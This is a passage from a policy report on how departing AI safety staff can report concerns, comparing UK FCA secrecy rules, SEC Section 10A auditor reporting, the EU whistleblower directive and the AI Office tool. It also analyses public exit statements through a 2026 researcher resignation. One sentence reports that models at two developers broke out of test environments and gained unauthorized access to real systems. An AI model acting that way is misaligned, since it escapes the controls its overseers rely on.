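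The same secrecy rule governs a firm's notice and an individual's report. The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, Section 348* bars the FCA from disclosing confidential information without the consent of the person who supplied it and, if different, the person it relates to. The rule also binds FCA staff, experts the FCA instructs, and anyone who obtains the information from them.

Information is confidential under section 348 if it relates to the business or other affairs of any person and the FCA received it in the course of its functions under the Act, whether or not the law required the sender to supply it. The exceptions are information that someone has already lawfully made public and summaries that do not reveal anything about a particular person.

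Because Section 348 requires two consents, it protects the firm a whistleblower accuses as well as the whistleblower. Suppose a trader leaves an investment firm and tells the FCA that the firm overvalues its clients' assets. Even if she is happy for the FCA to publish her report, the FCA also needs the firm's consent, because the information relates to the firm.

Section 348 also limits how much the FCA can tell her afterwards. If supervisors inspect the firm's books and find that she was right, their findings are confidential information about the firm, and she has no general right to hear them. The section does not stop her from repeating her own allegation to a journalist, because she did not get it from the FCA, although her contract or another law might.

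Section 349 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* lets the FCA disclose confidential information to help someone carry out a public function, if Treasury regulations permit it. The regulations can allow disclosure to the Treasury or a Secretary of State for any purpose, to bodies with public functions in the UK or abroad, and in connection with certain legal proceedings. They can also restrict how recipients use the information.

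An AI regulator with equivalent rules could send an exit statement to a security agency or a foreign counterpart, while the public saw only totals and anonymized summaries, as in California. But the exception for summaries would be less useful for AI than for finance. The FCA can describe a problem at "a small investment firm" without identifying the firm, whereas there are so few frontier developers that a summary mentioning a rushed test before a spring launch might identify the company.

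### Section 10A and the auditor's duty to report

The US has a confidential procedure for auditors alongside the public one. Congress added Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act in 1995 for cases in which an auditor comes across a likely illegal act at a client. GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a review by Congress's audit agency, describes the procedure:

1. The auditor informs the appropriate level of management as soon as possible, and makes sure that the board or its audit committee knows.
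2. The auditor considers whether the act has a material effect on the accounts, whether senior management has failed to take proper and timely action, and whether that failure would probably lead the auditor to resign or depart from its standard report. If all three are true, it reports its conclusions directly to the board or audit committee.
3. The board has one business day to inform the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
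4. If the copy does not arrive in time, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC.

If the auditor reports to the board on a Monday, the SEC should have the board's notice by Tuesday or the auditor's report by Wednesday. The board gets a chance to report the problem itself, but doing nothing will not keep the SEC from finding out. The auditor cannot avoid the duty by resigning.

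The reports go to the SEC's Office of the Chief Accountant, which passes them to the enforcement division and to the division that reviews company filings. They must describe the likely illegal act and its possible effect on the accounts. The SEC keeps them nonpublic because they are meant to help it enforce the law. Investors may still learn about part of the dispute if the auditor then leaves and the company has to file a Form 8-K, which is public but much less detailed and can follow the report by a few days.

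A duty to report makes the sender's position easier. Once the conditions are met, auditors must report a client's misconduct, and they can tell the client so. They don't have to decide whether they feel strongly enough about it to become whistleblowers. A safety evaluator who had to notify a regulator that her company had skipped a required test could likewise tell her manager that she was obliged to report it.

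Auditors have rarely used the procedure, however. GAO counted 29 reports between 1996, when the requirement took effect, and mid-May 2003, six of them by mid-December 1999. In fiscal year 2002, the SEC received about 2,800 public Forms 8-K on changes of auditor, about half of them only because the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had stopped practicing before the SEC. Even without those, there were roughly 200 public filings for each confidential report in a typical year of that period. These figures are more than twenty years old, so they are a better guide to how the design worked at first than to what auditors do now.

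According to GAO's *Review of Reporting Under Section 10A* (2000), SEC officials thought the number of reports was low because companies might be resolving the problems or auditors might be deciding that no report was required. Representatives of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's main body, accepted only the first explanation, arguing that management and boards usually act in time when an auditor raises a likely illegal act. On that view, the law could be working well even though it generates hardly any reports, because companies fix the problem to avoid having to tell the SEC.

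Some auditors stayed silent when the SEC thought they should have reported. By May 2003, the SEC had filed seven actions against auditors for alleged failures under Section 10A, about one for every four reports it had received. These cases make the profession's explanation hard to accept in full. But we can't tell from these numbers how common such failures were, because a problem produces no report if the board quickly fixes it or the auditor ignores it.

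To find missing reports, SEC staff looked for possible Section 10A cases when they reviewed public Forms 8-K on auditor changes and the letters that accounting firms had to copy to the SEC after losing a client. This is a practical reason to have some public filing even in a mainly confidential system. If an AI regulator received a developer's confidential notices and could also see a public list of safety staff who had left, it could ask why some departures had produced no notice.

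Section 10A's trigger is a likely illegal act, but much of what worries AI safety staff breaks no law. A version for AI would need a different trigger, such as a skipped evaluation. It could still use Section 10A's sequence, in which reports go first to management, then to the board, then to the regulator, with a day or two for each of the last steps.

### The EU's reporting tiers

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937* sets minimum standards for protecting people who report breaches of EU law in areas such as financial services, product safety and data protection. Member states implement it through their own laws, which may offer stronger protection. The Directive does not require anyone to report, but a person who chooses to can do so inside her organization, to an authority or, under certain conditions, to the public.

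The Directive covers more people and more kinds of conduct than California's SB 53. Contractors, shareholders, board members, trainees and job applicants can qualify, as can people who report after leaving a job, whereas it is unclear whether SB 53 protects former employees. A "breach" includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule, even if it is not strictly unlawful. The reporter can rely on reasonable suspicion, including suspicion that a breach is very likely to happen. To receive protection, she needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true when she reported it and that the Directive covered it.

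Private organizations with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days, have an impartial person or department follow up, and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. The channel must be open to current workers, but the organization can choose whether to open it to former workers. Someone who decides to write an exit statement after leaving may therefore have no internal channel to use.

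She can always go to a national authority, and she does not have to report internally first. Member states only have to encourage people to do so when the organization could deal with the breach effectively and the reporter sees no risk of retaliation. The authority must then:

- acknowledge the report within seven days, unless she asks it not to or an acknowledgement could expose her;
- follow up diligently;
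- give her feedback within three months, or six in duly justified cases;
- tell her the final outcome of any investigation that her report triggered, following national procedures.

Feedback means information about what the authority has done or plans to do, and why. Telling her only that her report is under consideration would not seem to meet that definition. National law may let authorities close a report because it is clearly minor or repeats an old one, but they must give her their reasons. They may also deal with serious breaches first when many reports arrive, if they still meet the feedback deadlines for the others. The FCA's secrecy rule has no comparable exception entitling a reporter to an explanation.

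Section 348 restricts disclosure of information about the firm, while Article 16 of the Directive mainly protects the reporter's identity. An authority needs her explicit consent to reveal it to anyone beyond the staff authorized to handle reports, unless the law imposes a necessary and proportionate obligation to disclose it in an investigation or court case, for example to let the accused defend itself. Even then, the authority must normally warn her first and explain its reasons in writing.

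Article 16 extends to any information from which someone could work out the evaluator's identity. If an authority asked the company why it had stopped her testing after three days, her former managers would probably guess who had complained. The authority could protect her by requesting the testing records for several models at once and finding the gap itself, but that takes more time and requires staff who can read the records.

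### When the Directive protects a public disclosure

Under Article 15, a person who discloses a breach publicly qualifies for protection if at least one of the following is true:

1. She reported to an authority, either directly or after reporting internally, and nobody took appropriate action within the time allowed for feedback.
2. She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example in an emergency or where there is a risk of irreversible damage.
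3. She has reasonable grounds to believe that, if she went to an authority, she would risk retaliation.
4. She has reasonable grounds to believe that an authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach effectively because of the particular circumstances. Examples are that someone may hide or destroy evidence, or that the authority may be colluding with the wrongdoer.

To meet the first condition, she must have given an authority the chance to act, even if her employer has already failed to do so. A prompt reply from the authority does not necessarily rule out a protected disclosure, because the test is whether anyone took appropriate action. An authority could write to her on day 80 and still have done nothing appropriate about the breach.

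The wait makes this condition poorly suited to objections to a launch. If the evaluator reported to an authority on the day her company released the model, the public might have been using it for three or even six months before she could rely on the authority's inaction. She would do better to argue that she had reasonable grounds to believe the breach *may* be an imminent or manifest danger. That requires less certainty than SB 53's danger ground because she need only believe that the danger is possible. She would still have to explain why three days of testing gave her those grounds.

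Meeting one of these conditions does not free a person to publish everything she knows. The Directive shields her from liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement only if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. The evaluator could argue this for a sentence about the shortened tests, but she could hardly argue it for the method that drew the dangerous capability out of the model, because readers do not need the method to understand that the company cut her testing.

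Article 24 requires member states to ensure that no agreement or condition of employment can waive or limit these rights. National free-expression rules that protect people who speak directly to the press also remain in place, so a person in some countries may have another route to protection.

### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI* describes the European AI Office as responsible for overseeing general-purpose AI models, which include frontier models. The Office, which is part of the European Commission, opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025, but legal protection for reports about the AI Act began only on August 2, 2026.

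Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning that early users of the tool had no legal protection against retaliation if they broke a nondisclosure agreement to report a potential breach of the Act. In the meantime, their main safeguard was confidentiality (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Some could also use existing protection if their report concerned another area of EU law, such as product safety or privacy.

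The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page invites reports from people "professionally connected" to providers of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Pingen gives employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies as examples. *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), by AIWI, a group that supports AI insiders, interprets eligibility in line with the Directive, based on whether a person learned the information through work. Former employees would therefore be eligible, although "professionally connected" could be read to exclude them, and the Directive protects them explicitly.

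According to *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a guide from Latvia's central bank, users can report possible breaches of the Act's rules on prohibited practices, transparency, high-risk systems and general-purpose models, as well as harmful practices that could affect health, safety, fundamental rights or public trust. The AI Office may be willing to read a report that does not allege a breach, but the Directive protects the reporter only if they had reasonable grounds to believe that a breach had occurred or was likely to occur.

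PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* summarizes the rules for general-purpose models in Articles 53 to 55. Providers of the most advanced models must conduct evaluations, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and meet duties on cybersecurity and serious incidents. The shortened test is direct evidence about whether the company met its duty to evaluate, so the evaluator would not need SB 53's danger ground or a broken promise in the company's framework.

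She could not use the AI Office's other channels for this. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* is open to any person or organization, but it excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55 and requires the complainant's name. A third channel accepts complaints under those articles, but only from companies that have built an AI system on someone else's model. They must sign the form, and PPC Land points out that the accused company may later gain access to the file to defend itself.

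The whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports, with supporting documents, in any official EU language. The reporter gets a secure inbox where she can follow the progress of her report and answer questions without giving her name. Anonymous tips often don't allow such follow-up questions. According to AIWI, three staff members receive all the reports and need the reporter's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI had some input into the channel's policies, so it is not a disinterested judge of them, and it says it could not verify how the protections work in practice.

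The AI Office has said that it will confirm receipt within seven working days, tell the reporter within 14 working days whether it is competent to handle the case, and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. These deadlines resemble the Directive's, but the Directive does not impose them on the AI Office. Its deadlines apply to "competent authorities," which it defines as national authorities, and the AI Office belongs to an EU institution. According to AIWI, the Office adopted the Directive's confidentiality standards voluntarily.

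Article 6(4) protects anyone who reports to an EU body, such as the AI Office, under the same conditions as someone who reports to a national authority. It is less clear how this works with Article 15. Suppose the evaluator reports to the AI Office, hears nothing for three months, and publishes a statement. She would argue that Article 6(4) entitles her to the same treatment as someone whom a national authority had ignored. Her former employer could reply that Article 15 covers only reports made through national channels and refers to a deadline that binds only national authorities. The evaluator seems to have the better argument, since otherwise people who used the specialist AI channel would have fewer rights than people who used a general one. Until a court settles the question, though, it would be safer for her to report to a national authority as well, or to rely on one of the other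 conditions in Article 15.

The bigger problem for staff in California is that, according to AIWI, protection against retaliation applies only to people whose contracts come under EU law, even though the AI Office accepts reports from outside the EU. SB 53 does not protect reports to the AI Office either, because the office is not among the recipients it allows. A Californian evaluator who used the tool would depend on staying anonymous, unless she also qualified under the SEC's whistleblower program by showing that her company had misled its shareholders. The EU's channel is probably the best fit for an exit statement about safety testing, but many of the people best placed to write one would have no legal protection when using it.

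The Commission does not appear to have published figures on how often people use the tool. The Directive requires member states to send the Commission yearly statistics on reports to their authorities, where these are available centrally, but it has no such requirement for the AI Office. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the Office has received hundreds of reports or none. Early numbers would be hard to interpret anyway, because the Office could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2, 2026, as Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes. The Office could publish an annual total without exposing anyone, and a legislature creating a similar channel should require one from the start.

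Only the EU routes come with a timetable for telling the sender what happened:

| Route | Sender | Trigger | Deadline for sending | Secrecy rule | Feedback to sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCA: departure notice | Firm (must) | Senior manager leaves a role for good | 10 business days; early alert in doubtful cases, within 1 where possible | Section 348: consent of source and subject, with exceptions for public functions | No set deadline |
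| FCA: individual report | Individual (may) | Her own concern | None | Section 348 | Limited by section 348 |
| SEC: Section 10A | Board, or auditor if the board does not act (must) | Likely illegal act, material to the accounts, that management has not remedied | Board 1 business day, auditor 1 more | Nonpublic | No set deadline |
| EU: national authority | Person with work-related information, including former workers (may) | Reasonable grounds to believe there is a breach of covered EU law | None | Identity kept to authorized staff, with narrow legal exceptions | Receipt in 7 days, feedback in 3 months or exceptionally 6 |
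| EU: AI Office tool | Person professionally connected to a provider (may) | Suspected breach of the AI Act or harmful practice | None | Voluntary commitment to the Directive's standards | Receipt in 7 working days, feedback in 3 months or exceptionally 6, by voluntary commitment |

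## What a public statement tells markets, legislators and the public

An authority that receives a confidential statement can inspect the developer, fine it or do nothing, and outsiders may never learn which. A public statement reaches people who have no legal power over the developer but can stop buying from it, turn down its job offers or vote to change the law. Publishing exit statements is worthwhile only if some of those people would act differently after reading one.

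If the evaluator whose company cut her testing from ten days to three says so publicly, a hospital that uses the company's model could delay installing the new version until someone finishes the tests. An investor could ask whether the company is likely to face lawsuits. A legislator could request the test records or cite the case in support of a bill. A researcher with job offers from the company and a competitor could choose the competitor. Recruits do seem to care about safety. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic for its safety reputation, a few months before he left with a public warning.

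Rival developers' reactions are the hardest to predict. A rival that reads about the three-day test could advertise its own ten-day tests, or it could decide to shorten them to keep up.

These readers also want different things from a statement. The hospital needs to know whether this model has a problem. The legislator may care more about whether the whole industry has one, and could learn something even from a departing researcher who doesn't accuse anyone of breaking a rule.

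### How much one statement should change a reader's mind

A reader can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to revise her opinion when she sees new evidence. Suppose that 10% of departures from frontier developers follow a serious breach of the company's safety commitments, and that departing staff make a critical exit statement in 40% of those cases and in 5% of the others. Staff who make such a statement when there was no serious breach may be sincere but have seen only part of the evidence or misjudged it.

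The probability of a breach, given a statement, is then:

(0.10 × 0.40) ÷ (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.040 ÷ 0.085 ≈ 47%

A reader who started with a 10% estimate that the company had committed a serious breach should therefore end up just under 50%. That is a big change from one document, but it is still slightly more likely than not that the company committed no serious breach.

These rates are invented, and the route would probably change them. Some people who would write to a regulator in confidence would not sign a public accusation. If publicity cut the rates to 20% and 2%, each statement would be slightly stronger evidence, at 53%, because weak complaints would fall proportionally more than well-founded ones. But half as many breaches would come to light. Publicity might instead deter people with good evidence and a career to protect, while people with a grievance carried on as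 before.

| Per 1,000 departures, 100 of them after a breach | Rates of 40% and 5% | Publicity cuts both, to 20% and 2% | Publicity cuts only the first, to 20% and 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements after a breach | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Statements with no breach | 45 | 18 | 45 |
| Probability of a breach, given a statement | 47% | 53% | 31% |
| Breaches that produce no statement | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Probability of a breach, given no statement | 7% | 8% | 9% |

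The best column depends on what the reader can do next. A regulator with inspectors should prefer the first, since it can check 85 leads and find 40 breaches instead of checking 38 and finding 20. An investor or customer has to act on the statement alone, so the small rise in the share of leads that reveal a breach, from 47% to 53%, matters more to them. But they also hear about fewer breaches, with 80 going unmentioned instead of 60. If publicity mainly discourages well-informed people, as in the last column, then publicity is worse for everyone.

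The reader's starting estimate matters too. Someone who thinks only 1% of departures follow a serious breach should put the chance of one at about 7% after reading the same statement. She and the reader who started at 10% could both reason well and still disagree about whether to act.

If a second statement from the same company were independent of the first, the two together would raise the probability from 10% to 88% under the original rates. But colleagues talk to each other, read the same internal documents and share the same worries, so the second statement usually adds much less. A form with specific questions could help, because two people separately giving the same date for a cancelled test is better evidence than two people separately saying they lost faith in the company.

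### When silence counts as bad news

Most departing staff say nothing in public. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), argued that buyers should treat a seller's silence as a bad sign when the seller knows how good the product is and can prove it.

In a simple example, five developers have safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each knows its own score and can publish proof of it for free. If nobody publishes, the public assumes that each developer is average, a 3. The developers with a 4 and a 5 therefore do better by publishing. Once they have, the silent developers average 2, so the one with a 3 publishes as well. That leaves an average of 1.5, and the developer with a 2 publishes to avoid being confused with the worst. Only the developer with a 1 stays silent, and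 the public can infer its score from its silence.

Applied to departures, the argument is that a researcher who stays quiet probably had concerns, because one who left on good terms would have every reason to say so. Saying so would please her old employer and do her no harm.

This argument works only if readers know that the silent party has something to disclose and could disclose it freely. A departing researcher may be silent because she signed a confidentiality agreement, dislikes attention, learned little about the company's safety from her work, or never thought anyone would care. Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that the argument fails when investors can't tell whether a manager has any information, because people with bad news can then hide among people with no news. In the example above, silence even lowers the probability of a breach from 10%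 to 7%, since nearly everybody who leaves an innocent company is silent.

Readers may also fail to draw the inference even when it is sound. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory game (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021). One player saw a number and could reveal it truthfully or withhold it, and the other had to guess it. The withheld numbers tended to be low, but the guessers were not suspicious enough and guessed too high.

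A duty to file removes many of the innocent explanations for silence. Suppose the law requires everyone who leaves to say whether safety concerns played a part in their departure. In the 900 cases without a breach, 855 people answer no and 45 leave the question blank through carelessness or dislike of forms. In the 100 breach cases, 50 people answer no and 50 leave it blank because they are unwilling to write "no" but afraid to write "yes." A blank answer now indicates a 53% chance of a breach, which makes it as informative as a signed public accusation, even though the person who left it blank has accused nobody.

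A developer could make severance pay conditional on answering "no", and if everyone accepted, readers would learn nothing from the answers. British auditors must give reasons for leaving and often give bland ones, which suggests that this danger is real. A legislature that wants blank answers to be informative therefore has to stop companies from bargaining over the form, much as the FCA's rules stop firms from contracting out of their notices.

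### What share prices show about auditors and directors

Financial economists have studied how investors respond to the closest equivalents of AI exit statements, though nobody has run an experiment on the statements themselves. Their usual method is the event study, in which researchers estimate how a share would normally have moved on a given day, based on how the whole market moved, and subtract that from its actual movement. If a share falls 4% on a day when it would normally have fallen 1%, its abnormal return is −3%. Adding up the abnormal returns over a few days around an announcement also captures trading by investors who heard early or reacted late.

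In *Market Reactions to Disclosure of Reportable Events* (2003), Scott Whisenant, Srinivasan Sankaraguruswamy and K. Raghunandan studied how share prices reacted to the warnings that companies must disclose when an auditor leaves, even if there was no disagreement. Prices fell when the disclosure cast doubt on the reliability of the company's accounts, but showed no clear reaction to disclosures about weak internal controls.

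Investors seem to have responded to warnings about a result they relied on, but not to warnings about the process behind it. This matters for the design of exit statements because most safety staff know more about process. A complaint about process, such as "The company cut my testing to three days," leaves investors to work out for themselves whether the model is dangerous, so they might ignore it too.

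In *Do Investors Care about Auditor Dismissals and Resignations?* (2010), Paul Griffin and David Lont found that investors do care about both, and that their reactions had become stronger over time. Anup Agrawal and Mark Chen found in *Boardroom Brawls* (2017) that when directors left in disputes, share prices fell on average when the dispute became public. A director's letter can cover any part of a company's operations or policies, so directors are probably a better comparison than auditors for a researcher who objects to a launch.

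Investors, then, don't treat departures in dispute as noise. But there are several reasons not to stretch this to AI:

- **Many developers have no share price.** OpenAI is privately held, and so was Anthropic when Coxon resigned. An event study of his departure is impossible. One of a later departure from Anthropic would be feasible, because the company went public on November 19, 2026, as the Associated Press reported.
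- **In the largest companies, the effect could be invisible.** Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising. A serious safety problem in one model might move the share price by less than an ordinary day's trading does.
- **Prices measure losses to shareholders.** If a model helped someone build a weapon, most of the harm would fall on people who own no shares in the developer. The price would reflect only what the company expected to pay in damages, fines and lost sales.
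- **Investors could read a warning as an advertisement.** A researcher who resigns because the models are becoming too powerful has also told the market that they are powerful.

The auditor studies are also hard to interpret because companies whose auditors resign tend to be in trouble already. Part of the fall in price may reflect other bad news from about the same time, and part of the news about the resignation may have leaked before the filing. The studies are better evidence that investors react than of how much investors learned from the filing itself.

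A public statement can also affect investors indirectly, by making it harder for a company to play down a risk. State of AI made this point the day after Coxon's resignation, when Anthropic was preparing the prospectus for its share offering. A prospectus must describe the risks to the business, and a company can be liable if it misleads investors. If Anthropic had underplayed the danger from its technology, its own staff would have been on record contradicting it. State of AI expected the company to write about regulation, reputation and liability instead of extinction. But Anthropic warned in the filing that AI may pose "existential risks to humanity," according to a headline in The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Anthropic had been giving similar warnings for years, so it might well have used those words anyway.

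### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced his departure on X on September 8, 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." He added that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade."

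The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Gambling with our lives* (2026). By the next day the announcement had over 115 million views, though some people may have been counted more than once.

Coxon's argument was narrower than the headlines suggested. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure, but he did not accuse either of faking it. He also thought that researchers who could see the hazards carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that it would have to.

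Coxon's exit statement, the most widely read in the industry's history, alleged no breach by Anthropic of the kind in the worked example. If he had sent the same text to a regulator in confidence, an inspector would have found little to investigate, because it described no skipped test or false report and gave no date. He offered a judgment about where the industry was heading, and legislators and voters are best placed to act on that. By contrast, a statement from the evaluator with the three-day test would give an inspector plenty to investigate but would probably not go viral.

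Coxon also falls outside most of the rules under discussion. He built models and did not test them for danger, so he was not safety staff as defined here, and a filing duty that applied only to safety staff would not have covered him.

#### The colleagues who agreed with him

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied publicly the next day. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and he put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence." Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that this could happen in the next few years.

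These replies are easier to attribute to the resignation than anything else that followed it, because Hubinger named Coxon and answered him directly. Posting the claim on X also let Hubinger see it and volunteer his own view. If Coxon had made it in a confidential report, a regulator would have had to think of asking Hubinger.

The replies made it very hard to doubt Coxon's claim about what people inside the companies believe, but they gave much less evidence about whether those people are right. Hubinger and Marks worked at the same company as Coxon and had presumably seen much of the same research, so their agreement is far from the independent second statement that would take a reader from 47% to 88%. Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate, and he also said that the risk from current models was low. State of AI pointed out that most headlines dropped this caveat.

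Most of the public will read only a sentence or two of a departing employee's statement, chosen by somebody else, whereas a regulator reads the whole document. Bayes' rule does not capture this drawback of the public route.

#### What Congress did

Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within three days. Their ideas ranged from a mandatory "kill switch" for AI systems to a ban on superintelligence. Most were Democrats, but a Republican, Anna Paulina Luna, wanted a special session on AI. House leaders showed little urgency. A senior committee Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. That lawmaker presumably already considered such outcomes unlikely, and the statement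 barely changed that view.

Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating an AI safety bill. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the draft would have created a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) claimed that Coxon's post had united senators from opposite ends of the debate behind the same legislation, which a decade of hearings had not done.

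The dates make this doubtful. Early on the morning of September 10, less than two days after the post, Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. Senators from opposing parties very rarely get that far in two days, so the talks had almost certainly started before Coxon resigned. A day later, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) described the return of old disputes, which a negotiation that began that week would not have had.

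The senators also did not end up supporting the same legislation. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill by September 29. Cruz said there was still no bipartisan agreement on the bill and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

Coxon may still have sped the talks up for a week or two, or made them politically harder to abandon. But legislators had other concerns too. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) mentioned those incidents, and earlier resignations by safety researchers, as background to the alarm.

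The earlier resignation of Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, offers a rough comparison. He left in February 2026 with a letter saying that "the world is in peril." Congress did not panic, even though his job was closer to safety than Coxon's and his message was at least as stark. By September, the models had broken into real systems, and a serving colleague confirmed Coxon's warning within a day. The News International attributed the different reaction to the confirmation. That may be right, but the break-ins could explain just as much, and two cases are too few to separate the two explanations.

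#### The hearing in New York

The effect is easier to trace in New York City, where the City Council would hardly have known which former employees to invite to a hearing without their public statements. Council Speaker Julie Menin asked Coxon to testify on October 5, at a hearing on a package of AI bills. The expected witnesses also included two other former employees of AI developers, Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send people after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them.

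Coxon told the Council that on the current path he thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs," according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Menin then asked the company representatives to estimate the chance of the worst case. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none would be acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best."

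This exchange shows the public route working about as well as it can for a legislature. A former employee made a claim, an elected official put it to the companies under some threat of compulsion, and everyone could judge the reply. But nobody at the hearing could check Dwyer's answer against a test result, and a city council has little power over how a company in San Francisco trains its models.

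Although Menin was benefiting from a very public resignation, she expected to learn some things only in private. Chen (2026) reported in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* that Menin encouraged current and former employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially."

Rival developers also responded with statements. Days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI all said AI development needed to slow down. ABC News noted that a coordinated slowdown still faced several obstacles. President Trump, who had called fears about AI a "hoax," signed an agreement with the companies in late September, but its steps were voluntary and largely left the companies to police themselves.

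A legislature should be careful about generalizing from any of this, because Coxon is famous for an exceptional statement and a public register would consist mostly of ordinary ones. Few people would read any one entry, but a journalist or a legislator's aide might notice that four evaluators had left the same company in one spring.

### Whether publication punishes companies on unproven claims

Companies can fairly object that a public statement damages them before anyone has established the facts. In the worked example, 45 of every 85 statements concern a company that committed no serious breach. Customers and recruits who avoid all 85 companies treat more than half of them unjustly, and a later correction rarely gets as much attention as the accusation.

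British financial firms recently won a similar argument. The FCA normally names a firm under investigation only in exceptional circumstances. In February 2024 it proposed to name firms whenever it judged this to be in the public interest, arguing that earlier publicity would deter misconduct, reassure the public that it was acting, and encourage witnesses and whistleblowers to come forward.

Financial firms and their trade bodies objected strongly. They pointed out that many investigations end without any finding against the firm, but by then its customers and investors may have left. The FCA revised the plan in November 2024, offering firms ten business days' notice instead of one and agreeing to consider the effect on the firm before naming it. The critics were not satisfied, and in February 2025 a House of Lords committee published a report titled *Naming and shaming: how not to regulate*.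 The next month the FCA dropped the new test, citing a lack of consensus.

The FCA kept some narrower changes. It can confirm an investigation that someone else has already made public, name unregulated businesses suspected of unlawful activity when doing so protects consumers, and publish more about its investigations without identifying the firms.

The dispute is a warning to anyone drafting a public filing rule for AI. The FCA had a large staff and decades of experience, and would have named a firm only after deciding there was enough to investigate. It still could not persuade the industry or Parliament that naming was fair. An exit statement would become public before any official had looked at it.

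However, readers can discount a departing researcher's public statement much more heavily than an FCA announcement that names a firm. The announcement tells them that an expert authority with access to the evidence suspects the firm of something, while the researcher's statement tells them that one former employee disagrees with the company. Readers already discount negative reviews, lawsuits and resignation letters in this way. The company can also answer at once, as it can when an auditor leaves, whereas a firm under investigation often can't say much until the case is over.

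The realistic alternative to a filing is a public statement, not silence. Coxon reached 100 million people without a statute. Anthropic got no advance copy and had no right to reply alongside the original, and no rule limited him to matters that either side could document. A short form with set questions and a company response would be fairer to developers than what they face now, but only if people used it instead of X, which a filing rule cannot guarantee.

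The company's reply is weaker if the register belongs to a government agency, because some readers will assume that the agency has checked the entries, despite any disclaimer. A reply also works better against specific factual claims than against general judgments. If a former employee writes that "the company planned ten days of testing and did three", the company can confirm, correct or explain that in a sentence, and if it is true, the company has little right to complain that customers know. No reply could settle a claim such as "the company is reckless", which may also do more damage.

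## Protecting trade secrets and dangerous technical detail

A developer that does not want to answer a public statement can try to block it by arguing that it contains trade secrets, and sometimes the developer will be right. But people arguing about confidentiality often fail to distinguish between information that a rival could profit from, information that embarrasses the company, and information that would help someone cause harm. One exit statement can contain all three, and each needs different treatment.

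### What counts as a trade secret

Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), almost any business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot easily find it out by proper means. An employee can reveal a trade secret without taking any documents, because facts she has memorized may qualify, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret* jury instruction.

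The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943*, or the Trade Secrets Directive, has a very similar definition of a trade secret. Its preamble excludes trivial information and the experience and skills that employees gain in the normal course of their work. An evaluator can therefore use her general knowledge of how to test a model in her next job, but she may not be free to use her old employer's best technique.

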